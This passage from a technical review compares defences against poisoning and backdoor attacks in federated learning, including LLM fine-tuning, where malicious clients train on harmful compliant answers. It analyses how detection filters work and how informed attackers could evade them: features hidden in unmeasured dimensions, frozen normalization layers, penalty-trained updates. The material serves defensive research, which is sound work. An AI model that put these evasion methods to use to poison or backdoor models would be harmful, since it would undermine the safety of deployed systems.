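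These clients usually train adapters instead. The most common type is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and adds a small trainable correction to some of its matrices. For a frozen $m\times n$ matrix $W$, the client uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is $m\times r$, $A$ is $r\times n$, the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8 its two adapter matrices have only 65,536. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is zero at first.

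Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, classify clients by how their $B$ matrices change in the model's first transformer layer. They flatten these changes into one vector, scale it to norm 1 and apply a logistic regression, which outputs the probability that the client is malicious. They don't state how many entries the vector has, but their total of 3.41 million adapter parameters is consistent with adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers. The vector would then have 40,960 entries, about 1.2% of the adapter's parameters.

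The classifier needs labelled attack samples, so before the federation starts, Tao and colleagues simulate honest and malicious clients and train the classifier on their updates. The honest clients train on ordinary chatbot conversations, and the malicious clients train on harmful questions with compliant answers. The malicious data contain no trigger and make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

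Safe-FedLLM tested its classifier on Llama 3.1 8B with 10 clients, 3 of them malicious, and randomly selected 3 of the 10 to take part in each round. Using only each client's final update, the classifier caught every malicious client in all four combinations of datasets and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of honest ones. In one combination, the model responded safely to 51.7% of harmful test requests under plain averaging, 60.2% under Multi-Krum and 84.4% under Safe-FedLLM. Without malicious clients, it responded safely to 90.8%.

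Multi-Krum was unlikely to do well in this test, because Krum can't tolerate any malicious clients when only three take part. A trained classifier can classify a single update without comparing it with others, so it still works in rounds with very few clients or a malicious majority. That is an advantage, but the test doesn't show that LoRA updates are a better representation than the ones the other defences use.

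The classifier also depends on details that have nothing to do with the attack. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the clients' adapters must start from the same random seed as the adapters used to train the classifier. The gradients show why. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, then, leaving out the constant,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^{\mathsf T},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\mathsf T}G$$

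At the start $B$ is zero, so $A$ doesn't change, and the change in $B$ is the full gradient projected through the random matrix $A$. A different seed gives a different projection, so the same training data produce a different vector.

$A$ and the gradient then change as training goes on, and the classifier's precision falls from round to round. Safe-FedLLM therefore stops updating its judgement of each client after round 20. In an alternative version, every client also trains a second adapter used only for detection, which avoids most of this drift. With between 20% and 50% of clients malicious, this version caught at least 99.3% of them and flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones. But the server has to trust a malicious client to train the second adapter on the same harmful data as the first.

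On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the version that uses only the final update did worse. With the same combination of datasets, the model responded safely to 69.0% of harmful requests, compared with 72.9% under Multi-Krum and 97.9% under the version with the second adapter.

### A feature from the normalization layers

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, avoid labelled attack samples by looking at normalization layers. A transformer has one before or after each of its main operations. It rescales a hidden vector $h$ to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a trainable gain $\gamma_k$ and, in some models, adds a trainable bias $\beta_k$:

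$$h'_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{s}+\beta_k$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. The feature is the change in all the gains and biases. For the GPT-style model in the tests, this is roughly 12,800 numbers out of about 22 million parameters, or one in 1,700.

The server keeps the most recent feature vector from every client it has seen. For each coordinate, it subtracts the median of the stored vectors and divides by their median absolute deviation, so that all coordinates have comparable scales. It then checks whether one or two bell-shaped groups better describe the current clients, penalizing the second group's extra parameters. If two groups fit better, it keeps the one closer to the stored median.

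Choosing the closer group rather than the larger one matters when the server samples clients at random. Li and colleagues simulated 200 clients and drew 20 in each round. If 40% of all clients are malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients in more than a tenth of rounds, and a rule that keeps the largest cluster would fail in those rounds. The stored features come from many rounds, so they still reflect the honest majority.

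The malicious clients replaced every word that the model should have predicted with a random one. Li and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, for which lower is better. These are the results for the GPT-style model with 40% of clients malicious:

| Defence | Perplexity, IID | Perplexity, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 1,591 | 1,596 |
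| Multi-Krum | 1,450 | 1,580 |
| FedLNS | 1,282 | 1,287 |

Without an attack, plain averaging gave 1,243 and 1,211, so FedLNS undid most of the attack's damage. It also outperformed six alternatives by 4% to 10% on a BERT-style and a LLaMA-style model.

These are very weak language models, though. A perplexity of 1,282 is equivalent to choosing at random among 1,282 equally likely words. The attack is also very crude. The best response to random targets is to predict all words with nearly equal probability, and training can move towards that by lowering the gains in the last normalization layer, which shrinks all the word scores at once. Training a backdoor that affects a few sentences would not lower the gains for this reason.

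Li and colleagues varied the number of stored clients and the grouping rule, but not the choice of parameters. Comparing the normalization-layer feature with 12,800 parameters from elsewhere in the model would show whether normalization layers are especially useful or whether the attack is strong enough to show up in any small sample.

FedLNS and Safe-FedLLM suit different deployments. FedLNS requires clients to train the normalization layers, which ordinary LoRA leaves frozen, while Safe-FedLLM requires adapters.

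### Models trained without labels

Some federated models are trained without labels, so an attacker has none to flip. In self-supervised learning, clients train an encoder on unlabelled images, typically by making it give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Each output is an embedding, which for ResNet-18 is a vector of 512 numbers. Someone later trains a small classifier on these embeddings for a particular task. During federated training, the model therefore has no output neuron for each label, so measures such as NEUPs can't be computed.

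An attacker can still plant a backdoor by making the encoder give every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as a picture of, say, a truck. Any classifier built on the encoder will then tend to label those images as trucks.

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmInspector*, compare what the clients' models do with the same images. Like DeepSight's DDifs, this tests the models' behaviour instead of their parameters. Backdoored models pull all embeddings slightly towards the target, even for clean images, so their embeddings resemble each other more than honest clients' do. The server proceeds as follows:

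1. Give an inspection image to every client's model and collect the embeddings.
2. For each client, add up the cosine similarities between its embedding and all the others.
3. Add one point to the client's score if this sum is at least as high as both the mean and the median over all clients. Otherwise subtract one.
4. Repeat for every inspection image, and reject clients whose final score is above zero.

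The tests used 25 clients with 2,000 images each, usually from two classes of CIFAR-10 or four of CIFAR-100, and 10 clients took part in each round. With 20% of clients malicious and all using the same trigger, EmInspector reduced attack success to 17.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.0% and 0.8% before the attack. Against each of the seven other defences, attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time. One of them, FLARE, also uses embeddings but rejects the clients whose embeddings are most unusual. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against FLARE on both datasets, so a defence based on embeddings can fail completely if it uses the wrong criterion to reject clients.

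EmInspector caught every malicious client at all proportions tested, but its false positive rate depends on how many attackers there are.

| Malicious clients | Honest clients wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 0% |

Because the boundary is based on the median, some clients always score above it, and without attackers those clients are honest. In the test without an attack, main-task accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 71.1% to 70.6%, but an honest client that regularly scores above the boundary may contribute very little. If the server knows roughly how many clients are malicious, it can set a stricter boundary. With 10% of clients malicious, this reduced false positives from 20% to zero.

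The server needs only a small number of unlabelled images, a much weaker requirement than a clean, labelled test set. Qian and colleagues normally used 100 images from the training set, but ten were enough on both CIFAR datasets and 50 were enough on STL10, which has larger photographs. Photographs of traffic signs also worked for a CIFAR-10 encoder, so a server could use public images instead of asking clients for any.

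Random noise worked as a substitute for real images when 40% of clients were malicious, but performed badly when fewer were. DeepSight's DDifs also use random inputs, so real images might improve them too, although DDifs measure predicted labels rather than embeddings.

### Do the chosen layers work against other attacks?

Layers that reveal one attack may not reveal another. *FedSurrogate* tested FedGrad, which uses only the output layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FedGrad caught every attacker that used the full or the divided trigger, but it also flagged 43% to 72% of honest clients. Against Neurotoxin, it caught 1% of attackers and flagged 98% to 100% of honest clients.

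FedGrad got almost every client wrong, which a filter with no information would not do. The output layer must still have separated malicious from honest clients nearly perfectly, and FedGrad then rejected the wrong group. In this case, the layer still separated clients under a new attack, but the rule for deciding which cluster was malicious failed.

Normalization layers may transfer less well. Qian and colleagues' attackers freeze these layers while planting the backdoor to make it more efficient and longer-lasting, not to avoid detection. Their models use a different kind of normalization from transformers, but an attacker could also freeze the normalization layers in a language model. The attacker's feature vector in FedLNS would then be all zeros. If honest clients' changes scatter around zero, the attacker would look more typical than any honest client.

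The most useful layer also differs between two studies of language models. ProtegoFed found poisoned examples best with the last transformer layer and worst with the first, whereas Safe-FedLLM separates clients almost perfectly with the first. ProtegoFed clusters single training examples without labels, while Safe-FedLLM trains a classifier on labelled updates, and a classifier can pick out a weak but consistent direction that clustering would miss. A layer that is useful for one method may therefore be useless for another, even on the same model.

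Tao and colleagues trained Safe-FedLLM's classifier using data from the same harmful collections that its malicious clients used, although they kept the individual examples separate. They had two such collections, BeaverTails and MaliciousGen, but don't report training on one and testing on the other. That experiment would still test only a new source of harmful answers. A client with a triggered backdoor and otherwise ordinary conversations would be a much harder test of whether the first layer was a good choice.

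## Which representation catches which attack?

Most published tests compare whole defences, which differ in how they cluster clients and treat suspicious updates as well as in the features they compute. The closest to a like-for-like comparison of features is an experiment in which Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight's components separately.

### The same attacks, one feature at a time

They filtered the same attacks with one of DeepSight's features at a time. Three filters each clustered clients by one feature and rejected those outside the main cluster. The features were the cosine distance between clients' output-bias changes, DDifs (how local training changes predictions on random inputs) and NEUPs (each output neuron's share of the update). A fourth filter rejected clients with few large NEUPs, without clustering. The table gives the share of poisoned models that each filter rejected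 in 10 of the 20 tests.

| Task | Attack | Cosine | DDifs | NEUPs | Count only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Usual setting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | A quarter of the attack data | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station | 10% attack data | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 60% |
| | Very low learning rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Three backdoors at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
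| Smart plug | 10% attack data | 0% | 100% | 100% | 36.7% |
| | 50% attack data | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Camera | 10% attack data | 16.7% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| | 50% attack data | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| | 80% attack data | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Clustering by NEUPs alone caught every poisoned model in all 20 tests, and so did the complete DeepSight filter. These results don't show a benefit from combining NEUPs with the other two features. But they leave out false positives, and a filter that rejected every client would also catch every poisoned model. NEUPs may be the best of the three features, or clustering by them may just have left the most clients outside the main cluster.

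Rieger and colleagues' explanation for the 0% that DDifs scored on word prediction suggests that the problem was the decision rule rather than the feature. People write about different things, so the 90 honest models differed widely, while the 10 poisoned models were very similar. The poisoned models formed the main cluster, and the filter rejected honest clients as outliers. DDifs must have separated the attackers quite well for this to happen. A rule that penalizes the tightest group, as FoolsGold does, might have caught them all with the same feature.

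When attack data made up 10% of a malicious client's training data, the cosine filter failed on the plug and the camera, where DDifs worked, but succeeded on the weather station, where DDifs failed. Most of that client's data is ordinary, so its output biases probably move in much the same direction as an honest client's. NEUPs may do better because they also use the output weights.

The very low learning rate affected only DDifs, the one feature of the three that depends on the update's length. DDifs caught all the attackers on the camera at 10% attack data but only 56.7% at 50%, which is harder to explain because a stronger backdoor should be easier to find. The clusters may have depended on small differences between clients, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much they vary.

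The paper also gives two different results for weak backdoors. With 10% attack data on the weather station, the complete filter caught every attacker in the ablation but missed 6 of 25 in the main experiments. The two tests may have used different numbers of attackers, because 63.3% matches 19 out of 30 but no whole number out of 25.

### Whole defences against backdoors

Rieger and colleagues also compared DeepSight with earlier defences on the weather station, with 25 malicious clients among 100. They report each filter's precision and the share of accepted models that were honest, which together give the number of clients of each kind it rejected. For example, Krum keeps one update and rejects 99. Its precision was 24.2%, so 24 of the 99 rejected updates were malicious, and the one it kept was also malicious.

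| Defence | What it compares | Malicious clients rejected (of 25) | Honest clients rejected (of 75) | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Distances between whole updates | 24 | 75 | 100% |
| Auror | Selected single parameters | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| AFA | Cosine distance to the average model | 1 | 21 | 100% |
| FoolsGold | Cosine similarity between histories | 18 | 37 | 100% |
| FLGuard | Cosine distances between whole models | 25 | 17 | 0% |
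| DeepSight | Label features | 25 | 0 | 0% |

FLGuard is an earlier name for FLAME. It stopped the backdoor just as completely as DeepSight did, but rejected 23% of the honest clients.

Krum may choose a malicious update because it is short. The attackers in these tests normally used a tenth of the honest clients' learning rate, which can make an update short even after some scaling. If honest updates have length $r$ and are at right angles to each other, the squared distance between two of them is $2r^2$. An update half as long and at right angles to them has a squared distance of only $1.25r^2$ from each, so Krum selects it.

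FoolsGold's result depended heavily on the data. On word prediction, it rejected all 10 attackers and no honest clients, because honest writers differ and the attackers resemble each other. On smart-device traffic, which is much the same in every home, it penalised about half of the honest clients.

Fereidooni and colleagues later compared FreqFed with many of the same defences on three tasks, again with 25% of clients malicious. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

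| Defence | Word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | – / 22.6% | – / 86.6% | – / 96.7% |
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 100% / 56.0% | 100% / 85.4% |
| Krum | 100% / 21.3% | 100% / 23.9% | 100% / 91.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 0% / 77.6% | 0% / 95.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.5% | 0% / 85.6% | 0% / 96.1% |
| DeepSight | 0% / 22.6% | 0% / 83.9% | 0% / 96.5% |
| FreqFed | 0% / 22.6% | 0% / 86.5% | 0% / 96.5% |

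FreqFed, FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight all reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, although Fereidooni and colleagues call FreqFed the only defence that is effective on all of them. FreqFed's advantage is in main-task accuracy, mostly on CIFAR-10, where it leads FLAME by 0.9 points. FLAME's clipping and added noise could easily explain that gap.

Backdoor accuracy can also be zero because the model barely works. Auror reached 0% on CIFAR-10 with a main-task accuracy of 30.1%.

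FoolsGold's 0% on network traffic also conflicts with the 100% that Rieger and colleagues measured with the same share of attackers. The two tests may have used different devices or attack settings.

### Untargeted attacks separate the defences more clearly

Fereidooni and colleagues found much larger differences when 49% of clients tried to ruin the model. The table gives main-task accuracy under two of the attacks from FreqFed's own tests: random labels and the optimised attack, which keeps malicious models close to honest ones.

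| Dataset and attack | No attack | No defence | Krum | FoolsGold | FLAME | DeepSight | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 77.3% | 35.8% | 45.4% | 48.9% | 65.4% | 63.7% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, optimised | 77.3% | 10.0% | 44.7% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| MNIST, random labels | 98.6% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 52.1% | 64.1% | 64.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, optimised | 98.6% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 56.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 98.3% |
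| EMNIST, random labels | 81.4% | 13.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 61.1% | 59.3% | 81.2% |
| EMNIST, optimised | 81.4% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 44.3% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 81.3% |

DeepSight's trouble here may come from its design. It looks for clients whose training labels are unusually narrow, but an untargeted attack doesn't need a dominant label. The honest clients in these tests drew 30% of their data from a single class, so on CIFAR-10 about 37% of each one's labels were the same. A client with random labels has about 10% of each, so it looks more varied than an honest client.

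Better clustering wouldn't solve this problem. Even if DeepSight put all the attackers in one cluster, it would reject that cluster only if it had flagged at least a third of the members based on the count. Attackers with high counts can also raise the boundary for everyone else. If 49 of 100 clients are malicious and all have higher counts than the honest ones, the median is about the highest honest count, and DeepSight flags any honest client whose count is less than half of that.

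NEUPs would also miss an attacker that reverses its honest update, and clipping would not help much because reversing an update doesn't change its length. If 51 clients send the same update and 49 send its reverse, the average is 2% of the honest update.

However, these results don't show that label features are generally worse than whole-model cosines. DeepSight trails FLAME by 13.9 points against the optimised attack on CIFAR-10 but slightly outperforms it in three of the other five tests. Rieger and colleagues designed DeepSight only for backdoors, not untargeted attacks.

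The gap between FLAME and FreqFed is more informative, since both cluster clients by the cosine distance between their models. The gap is 29 points on MNIST with the optimised attack. Clipping and noise reduced FLAME's performance by at most about a point in the backdoor tests, so they probably don't explain the whole gap. FLAME's filter must have made mistakes that FreqFed's didn't. FreqFed's use of low frequencies may explain the difference, or the two defences may use different clustering settings.

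Those settings matter a lot when 49% of clients are malicious. With 100 clients, the attackers can form the largest cluster if just three honest clients fall outside the honest cluster.

### Independent tests disagree

Dao and colleagues tested FLAME and Multi-Krum in the same CIFAR-10 setup as DeepSight, with an average of one attacker among the 10 clients in each round. They also used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split by writer, with 30 clients in each round. The triggers were either a fixed pixel pattern or rare natural images. The table gives recall, then precision, for rounds with at least one attacker.

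| Defence | CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | CIFAR-10, rare images | FEMNIST, pixel pattern | FEMNIST, rare images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% / 4.1% | 7.0% / 2.6% | 69.4% / 13.5% | 7.0% / 1.4% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% / 6.7% | 7.7% / 5.4% | 93.7% / 58.1% | 56.7% / 38.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 83.5% / 83.5% | 26.3% / 26.3% | 2.1% / 2.1% |

The simplest representation, the whole update, did best on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum, which measures distances between whole updates, had an advantage because Dao and colleagues supplied the number of attackers in each round, and it rejected exactly that many updates. But rejecting the same number at random would catch only about 18% of attackers, so these distances contained a strong signal in this test. The attackers must have changed their updates by much more than the shift of 30 in the million-coordinate example.

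On FEMNIST, DeepSight did best. The label mixes of honest clients may explain the difference. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so an honest writer has under 2% of examples in an average class, while an attacker gives the target label to about 31% of its examples, about twenty times the honest share. On CIFAR-10, many honest clients also have a dominant class.

Multi-Krum's 2.1% on rare images is well below the roughly 13% expected by chance on FEMNIST, so the attackers' updates must have been closer to the other updates than typical honest updates were.

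Some of these results contradict earlier ones. Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight cut the accuracy of a rare-image backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 53.1% to 7.1%, also with 10 randomly chosen clients in each round. Dao and colleagues found a backdoor accuracy of 49.7% with DeepSight and 46.6% with plain averaging. In Rieger and colleagues' test, DeepSight also lowered main-task accuracy from 86.5% to 80.5%, so it was probably changing the model considerably.

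Krum's results vary the most between tests. Its backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% in Fereidooni and colleagues' test and 5.1% in Dao and colleagues' main test, which used a pixel pattern. It was 75.8% in another test, where attackers scaled up their updates for a single round. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates were far from honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose one of them. Comparing updates by the same distances can therefore block a backdoor or let it through, depending on how many attackers are in a round and how they train.

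The benchmarks also give conflicting results for FLAME. In its tests with a central server, *BackDFL* found that FLAME and Multi-Krum limited attack success to about 16–21%, while DeepSight was among the defences that left it as high as 84%. Dao and colleagues got similar results for Multi-Krum and for DeepSight on CIFAR-10, but their pixel backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time against FLAME. *BackDFL* normally has every client take part in every round, which gives FLAME's clustering a steadier honest majority than a random draw of 10 clients. Its task was probably easier too, since all methods reached at least 94% accuracy, while Dao and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model with 74%.

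The evidence on FLAME's false positives is more consistent. FLAME rejected 23% of honest clients on the weather station and about 32% in Abacha and colleagues' tests. In rounds without attackers, Dao and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 39.3% for FLAME and 25.6% for DeepSight. Multi-Krum's rate was zero, but only because the server was told there were no attackers.

*SoK* (2025) is the broadest study, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 combinations of settings. The defences include Krum, Auror, FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME, but not FreqFed. The most damaging model-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 included two crude ones, random noise and reversed signs. On MNIST, they included ALIE, which uses the statistics of updates to avoid detection. A defence's rank can therefore change with the choice of attack, even on simple image datasets.

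A filter on updates can't remove a weakness that the clean model already has, whichever representation it uses. In an attack called IBA, the attacker trains a generator to produce the most effective trigger. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the attackers, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began.

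### Representations against attacks

The table below summarizes the results so far. A backdoor counts as strong if at least 30% of the attacker's data is attack data, and weak if about 10% or less is. "Measured" means someone tested a filter using that representation, "inferred" means the answer follows from how the representation works, and "mixed" means results differ between tests.

| Representation | Scaled or random updates | Label flipping | Strong backdoor | Weak backdoor | Optimised untargeted |
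|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between whole updates | Mixed (measured) | No (measured) | Mixed (measured) | No (inferred) | Partly (measured) |
| Cosine between whole models | Yes for scaling (inferred) | Partly, for random labels (measured) | Mixed (measured) | No (inferred) | Partly (measured) |
| Output-layer gradients | Only if the filter uses length (inferred) | Yes (measured) | Mixed (measured) | No (inferred) | Unknown |
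| NEUPs alone | No for scaling (inferred) | Unknown | Yes, false positives unknown (measured) | Yes, false positives unknown (measured) | Unknown |
| DDifs alone | Yes for scaling (inferred) | Unknown | Mixed (measured) | Mixed (measured) | Unknown |
| DeepSight's features together | Unknown | Partly, for random labels (measured) | Mixed (measured) | Mixed (measured) | Partly (measured) |
| Low-frequency coefficients | Yes for random updates (measured) | Yes, for random labels (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
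| A few chosen layers | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |

The row for low-frequency coefficients looks best, but it relies on Fereidooni and colleagues' tests of their own method, FreqFed. For the weak backdoor, they varied the share of attack data from 10% to 100% and found that FreqFed worked throughout. Huang and Yang's independent test was less favourable. The other rows look worse partly because more people have tested those representations, on more kinds of data.

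For selected layers, FedRoLA reports one detection rate for five untargeted attacks combined. It doesn't report a separate rate for optimised attacks, so the table marks that cell as unknown.

### What else differs between the defences

Even the measured cells describe complete filters, and the clustering algorithm alone can decide whether a filter works. Rieger and colleagues showed this on network traffic with 25 malicious clients, 5 of which sent random updates as a distraction:

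- K-means, which had to form exactly two clusters, accepted the remaining poisoned models.
- HDBSCAN, limited to one cluster plus outliers, rejected many honest clients.
- HDBSCAN with a free choice of clusters separated all the groups.

Backdoor accuracy is a poor measure of a representation when a defence also uses clipping, as DeepSight and FLAME do but FreqFed doesn't, because clipping can suppress a backdoor that the filter misses. In DeepSight's original CIFAR-10 test, backdoor accuracy was 0% although the filter rejected no clients. Precision and recall avoid this problem, but Fereidooni and colleagues' comparison with other defences gives only accuracies.

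DeepSight, FLAME and FreqFed also share authors, including Phillip Rieger. People who helped design a defence are less likely to make mistakes when they rerun it, but the three defences were also tested under similar conditions. DeepSight and FreqFed were tested mainly against constrain-and-scale attacks, with about a quarter of clients malicious. Scaling makes an attacker easier to see in whole-model distances, and a large, steady group of attackers is easier to cluster than a single one. The independent CIFAR-10 tests, where FLAME and DeepSight did worst, mostly had one or two attackers in a round of ten clients, without scaling.

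## What happens when the attacker knows the representation?

Rieger et al. and Fereidooni et al. both assume an attacker who knows the server's algorithm. Such an attacker can work out which updates the filter accepts and look for a harmful one among them.

### Many updates share the same features

A representation with fewer numbers than the update gives many different updates the same features. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, illustrate this with a two-parameter model. Suppose the global model is (1, 1) and the server records only the cosine between it and each client's model. The models (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) both give a cosine of 0.949, although one client raised the first parameter and the other lowered it.

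The general case is easiest to see when the features are linear, so that a matrix $A$ turns an update $\Delta$ into $k$ numbers. If $\Delta_h$ is an honest update and $v$ is any change with $Av=0$, then

$$A(\Delta_h+v)=A\Delta_h$$

In a model with $d$ parameters, the possible changes $v$ fill a space of at least $d-k$ dimensions. FreqFed's projection keeps about 338,000 of 2.7 million coefficients, leaving roughly 2.4 million dimensions uncovered. NEUPs have the same weakness even though they aren't linear, because an update and its exact reverse have identical NEUPs.

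This doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, because $v$ must also do damage. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the model strengthens the backdoor fastest, and let $g_0$ be the part of $g$ that the features don't capture. A small hidden change strengthens the backdoor by about

$$g\cdot v=g_0\cdot v\leq\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$$

If the features capture all of $g$, then $g_0$ is zero and no small hidden change helps the attacker. If they capture very little of it, the attacker loses almost nothing by keeping the features honest. What $A$ captures therefore matters more than how many numbers it keeps. (The argument is only approximate for large changes, because $g$ changes as the model does.)

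Keeping the whole update doesn't solve the problem either. Honest clients differ, so the server has to accept a range of updates. In the million-coordinate example, that range easily included the malicious shift of 30.

### Does the attack need what the filter measures?

Some features are tied to the attack's effect, such as an update's length when the server averages updates. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and the server clips every update to length $S$, the attackers can contribute at most $S/4$ to the average, however they train. That may still be enough for a simple backdoor.

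Other features only tend to accompany attacks. In many of the experiments described earlier, the attackers used a lower learning rate than honest clients, trained for more passes, or all sent similar updates. A filter can score well by detecting these patterns, but an attacker may be able to avoid them without making the attack much less effective.

The output layer is somewhere in between. Training on a false label changes the output neurons in the first step, but a network can also learn a backdoor largely in its earlier layers.

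DeepSight aims to ensure that an attacker can evade its filter only by weakening the backdoor. The best evidence for this is that attackers who got past the filter used too little attack data for the backdoor to matter. In the weather-station tests, they got past it when only 5% to 10% of their data was attack data. From tests on three devices, Rieger and colleagues conclude that a backdoor needs at least 20% attack data to have much effect when the server clips updates.

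But this gap depends on the backdoor and on the honest clients' data. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the attackers didn't try to evade DeepSight, and nearly a third of each attacker's data was attack data. DeepSight still missed most of them, and the backdoor usually succeeded.

### What a test against an informed attacker has to show

Many defences have never been tested against a serious attempt to evade them. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. They recommend testing each defence against strong attacks designed to defeat it.

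Such a test reveals much about a representation only if two conditions hold. The attack must succeed without a defence, since otherwise the filter has nothing to stop. The malicious clients' features must also come close to those of honest clients, or the test shows only that this attempt at evasion failed.

### DeepSight's tests

NEUPs and the count of large NEUPs depend entirely on the output layer, so Rieger and colleagues tested an attacker who left that layer unchanged. The malicious client's own model didn't learn the backdoor, even with 90% attack data and up to 100,000 passes through the data. Backdoor accuracy in the global model stayed at 0% even when more than half of the clients were malicious.

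This is evidence that the backdoor needed the output layer, at least in this model, but it doesn't test the filter. An unchanged output layer wouldn't look like an honest client's, because all its update energies are zero and its NEUPs are therefore undefined (0/0). A server could reject any client that sends one.

The result may also be specific to the network. The intrusion detector's last hidden layer consists of gated recurrent units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. If the output weights can't change, these bounds limit how far the earlier layers can raise the score of the attacker's label. Many image classifiers have no such limit, and Krauß and Dmitrienko found that a backdoor in an image classifier could still work when its output layer resembled an honest client's.

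Rieger and colleagues also tested an attack on DDifs, the changes in a model's predictions on random inputs. The attacker trained with a penalty for DDifs that differed from honest ones, and could use the real honest models as a guide. They tried 11 weights for the penalty. The attack got past DDifs, but the complete filter still stopped it.

In the ablation, clustering by DDifs alone caught none of these attackers at one penalty setting, while clustering by NEUPs or by cosine distance caught all of them. When the attackers combined the penalty with several other changes, DDifs caught 20% and the other two features again caught 100%. The combination therefore still works when one feature fails. But the penalty covered only DDifs, so these tests don't show what happens when an attacker tries to match all three features.

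Rieger and colleagues also tried to confuse the clustering. In a test with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, they varied the strength of the backdoor among the attackers so that the weakest would link the rest to the honest cluster. The filter accepted 19 of the attackers and every honest client, and backdoor accuracy was 0%. The 19 had very little attack data and made up 14% of the accepted clients, so this result fits the claim that attackers who pass the filter are too weak to matter.

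### FreqFed's tests

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed in a similar way. In one test, the attacker's training penalized differences between its model's low-frequency coefficients and those of an honest model. The attacker either knew the honest clients' models or estimated them by training on its own honest data. In a second test, all malicious clients sent identical or nearly identical models. In a third, the attacker tried to confine the backdoor to high frequencies.

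| Test | Dataset | Malicious clients | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, honest models known | MNIST | 25% | 95.4% | 0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Penalty, honest models estimated | MNIST | 25% | 93.8% | 0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Identical malicious models | CIFAR-10 | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| Backdoor confined to high frequencies | MNIST | 30% | 0% | 0% |
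| | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty tests meet the first requirement, since the backdoor worked without a defence. It's less clear that they meet the second. Fereidooni and colleagues report results for only one setting, with 70% of the weight on the main and backdoor tasks and 30% on the penalty. They don't report how close the malicious clients' coefficients came to those of honest clients.

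The penalty may have had little effect because it was a cosine distance between models that share most of their weights, and such distances are tiny. If the low-frequency part of each update is 1% as long as that of the global model, and the updates are at right angles to each other and to the global model, the distance is about 0.0001. The ordinary training loss may be thousands of times larger. Krauß and Dmitrienko warn that a penalty so much smaller than the other losses has little influence on training. If that happened here, FreqFed detected attackers whose features had hardly changed.

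The test with identical models was instead meant to make the malicious clients the largest cluster when each honest client had images of only one class. FreqFed reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% at every share of malicious clients from 10% to 49%, whether training began from a random or a pre-trained model.

That is an impressive result for the clustering, but the malicious models had no need to resemble honest ones, so we can infer little from it about whether an attacker can imitate honest low frequencies.

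Fereidooni and colleagues also tested triggers spread across the frequencies of an image, and FreqFed again reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%. FreqFed doesn't measure those frequencies, so this test, like the one with the audio trigger, doesn't involve an attack on the representation.

Most of these tests give the attacker unusual advantages, such as control of nearly half the clients or access to honest models. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that security tests should use realistic numbers of attackers. This criticism is fair, but using many attackers in a test doesn't make up for a weak attempt to evade detection.

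### The backdoor that failed without a defence

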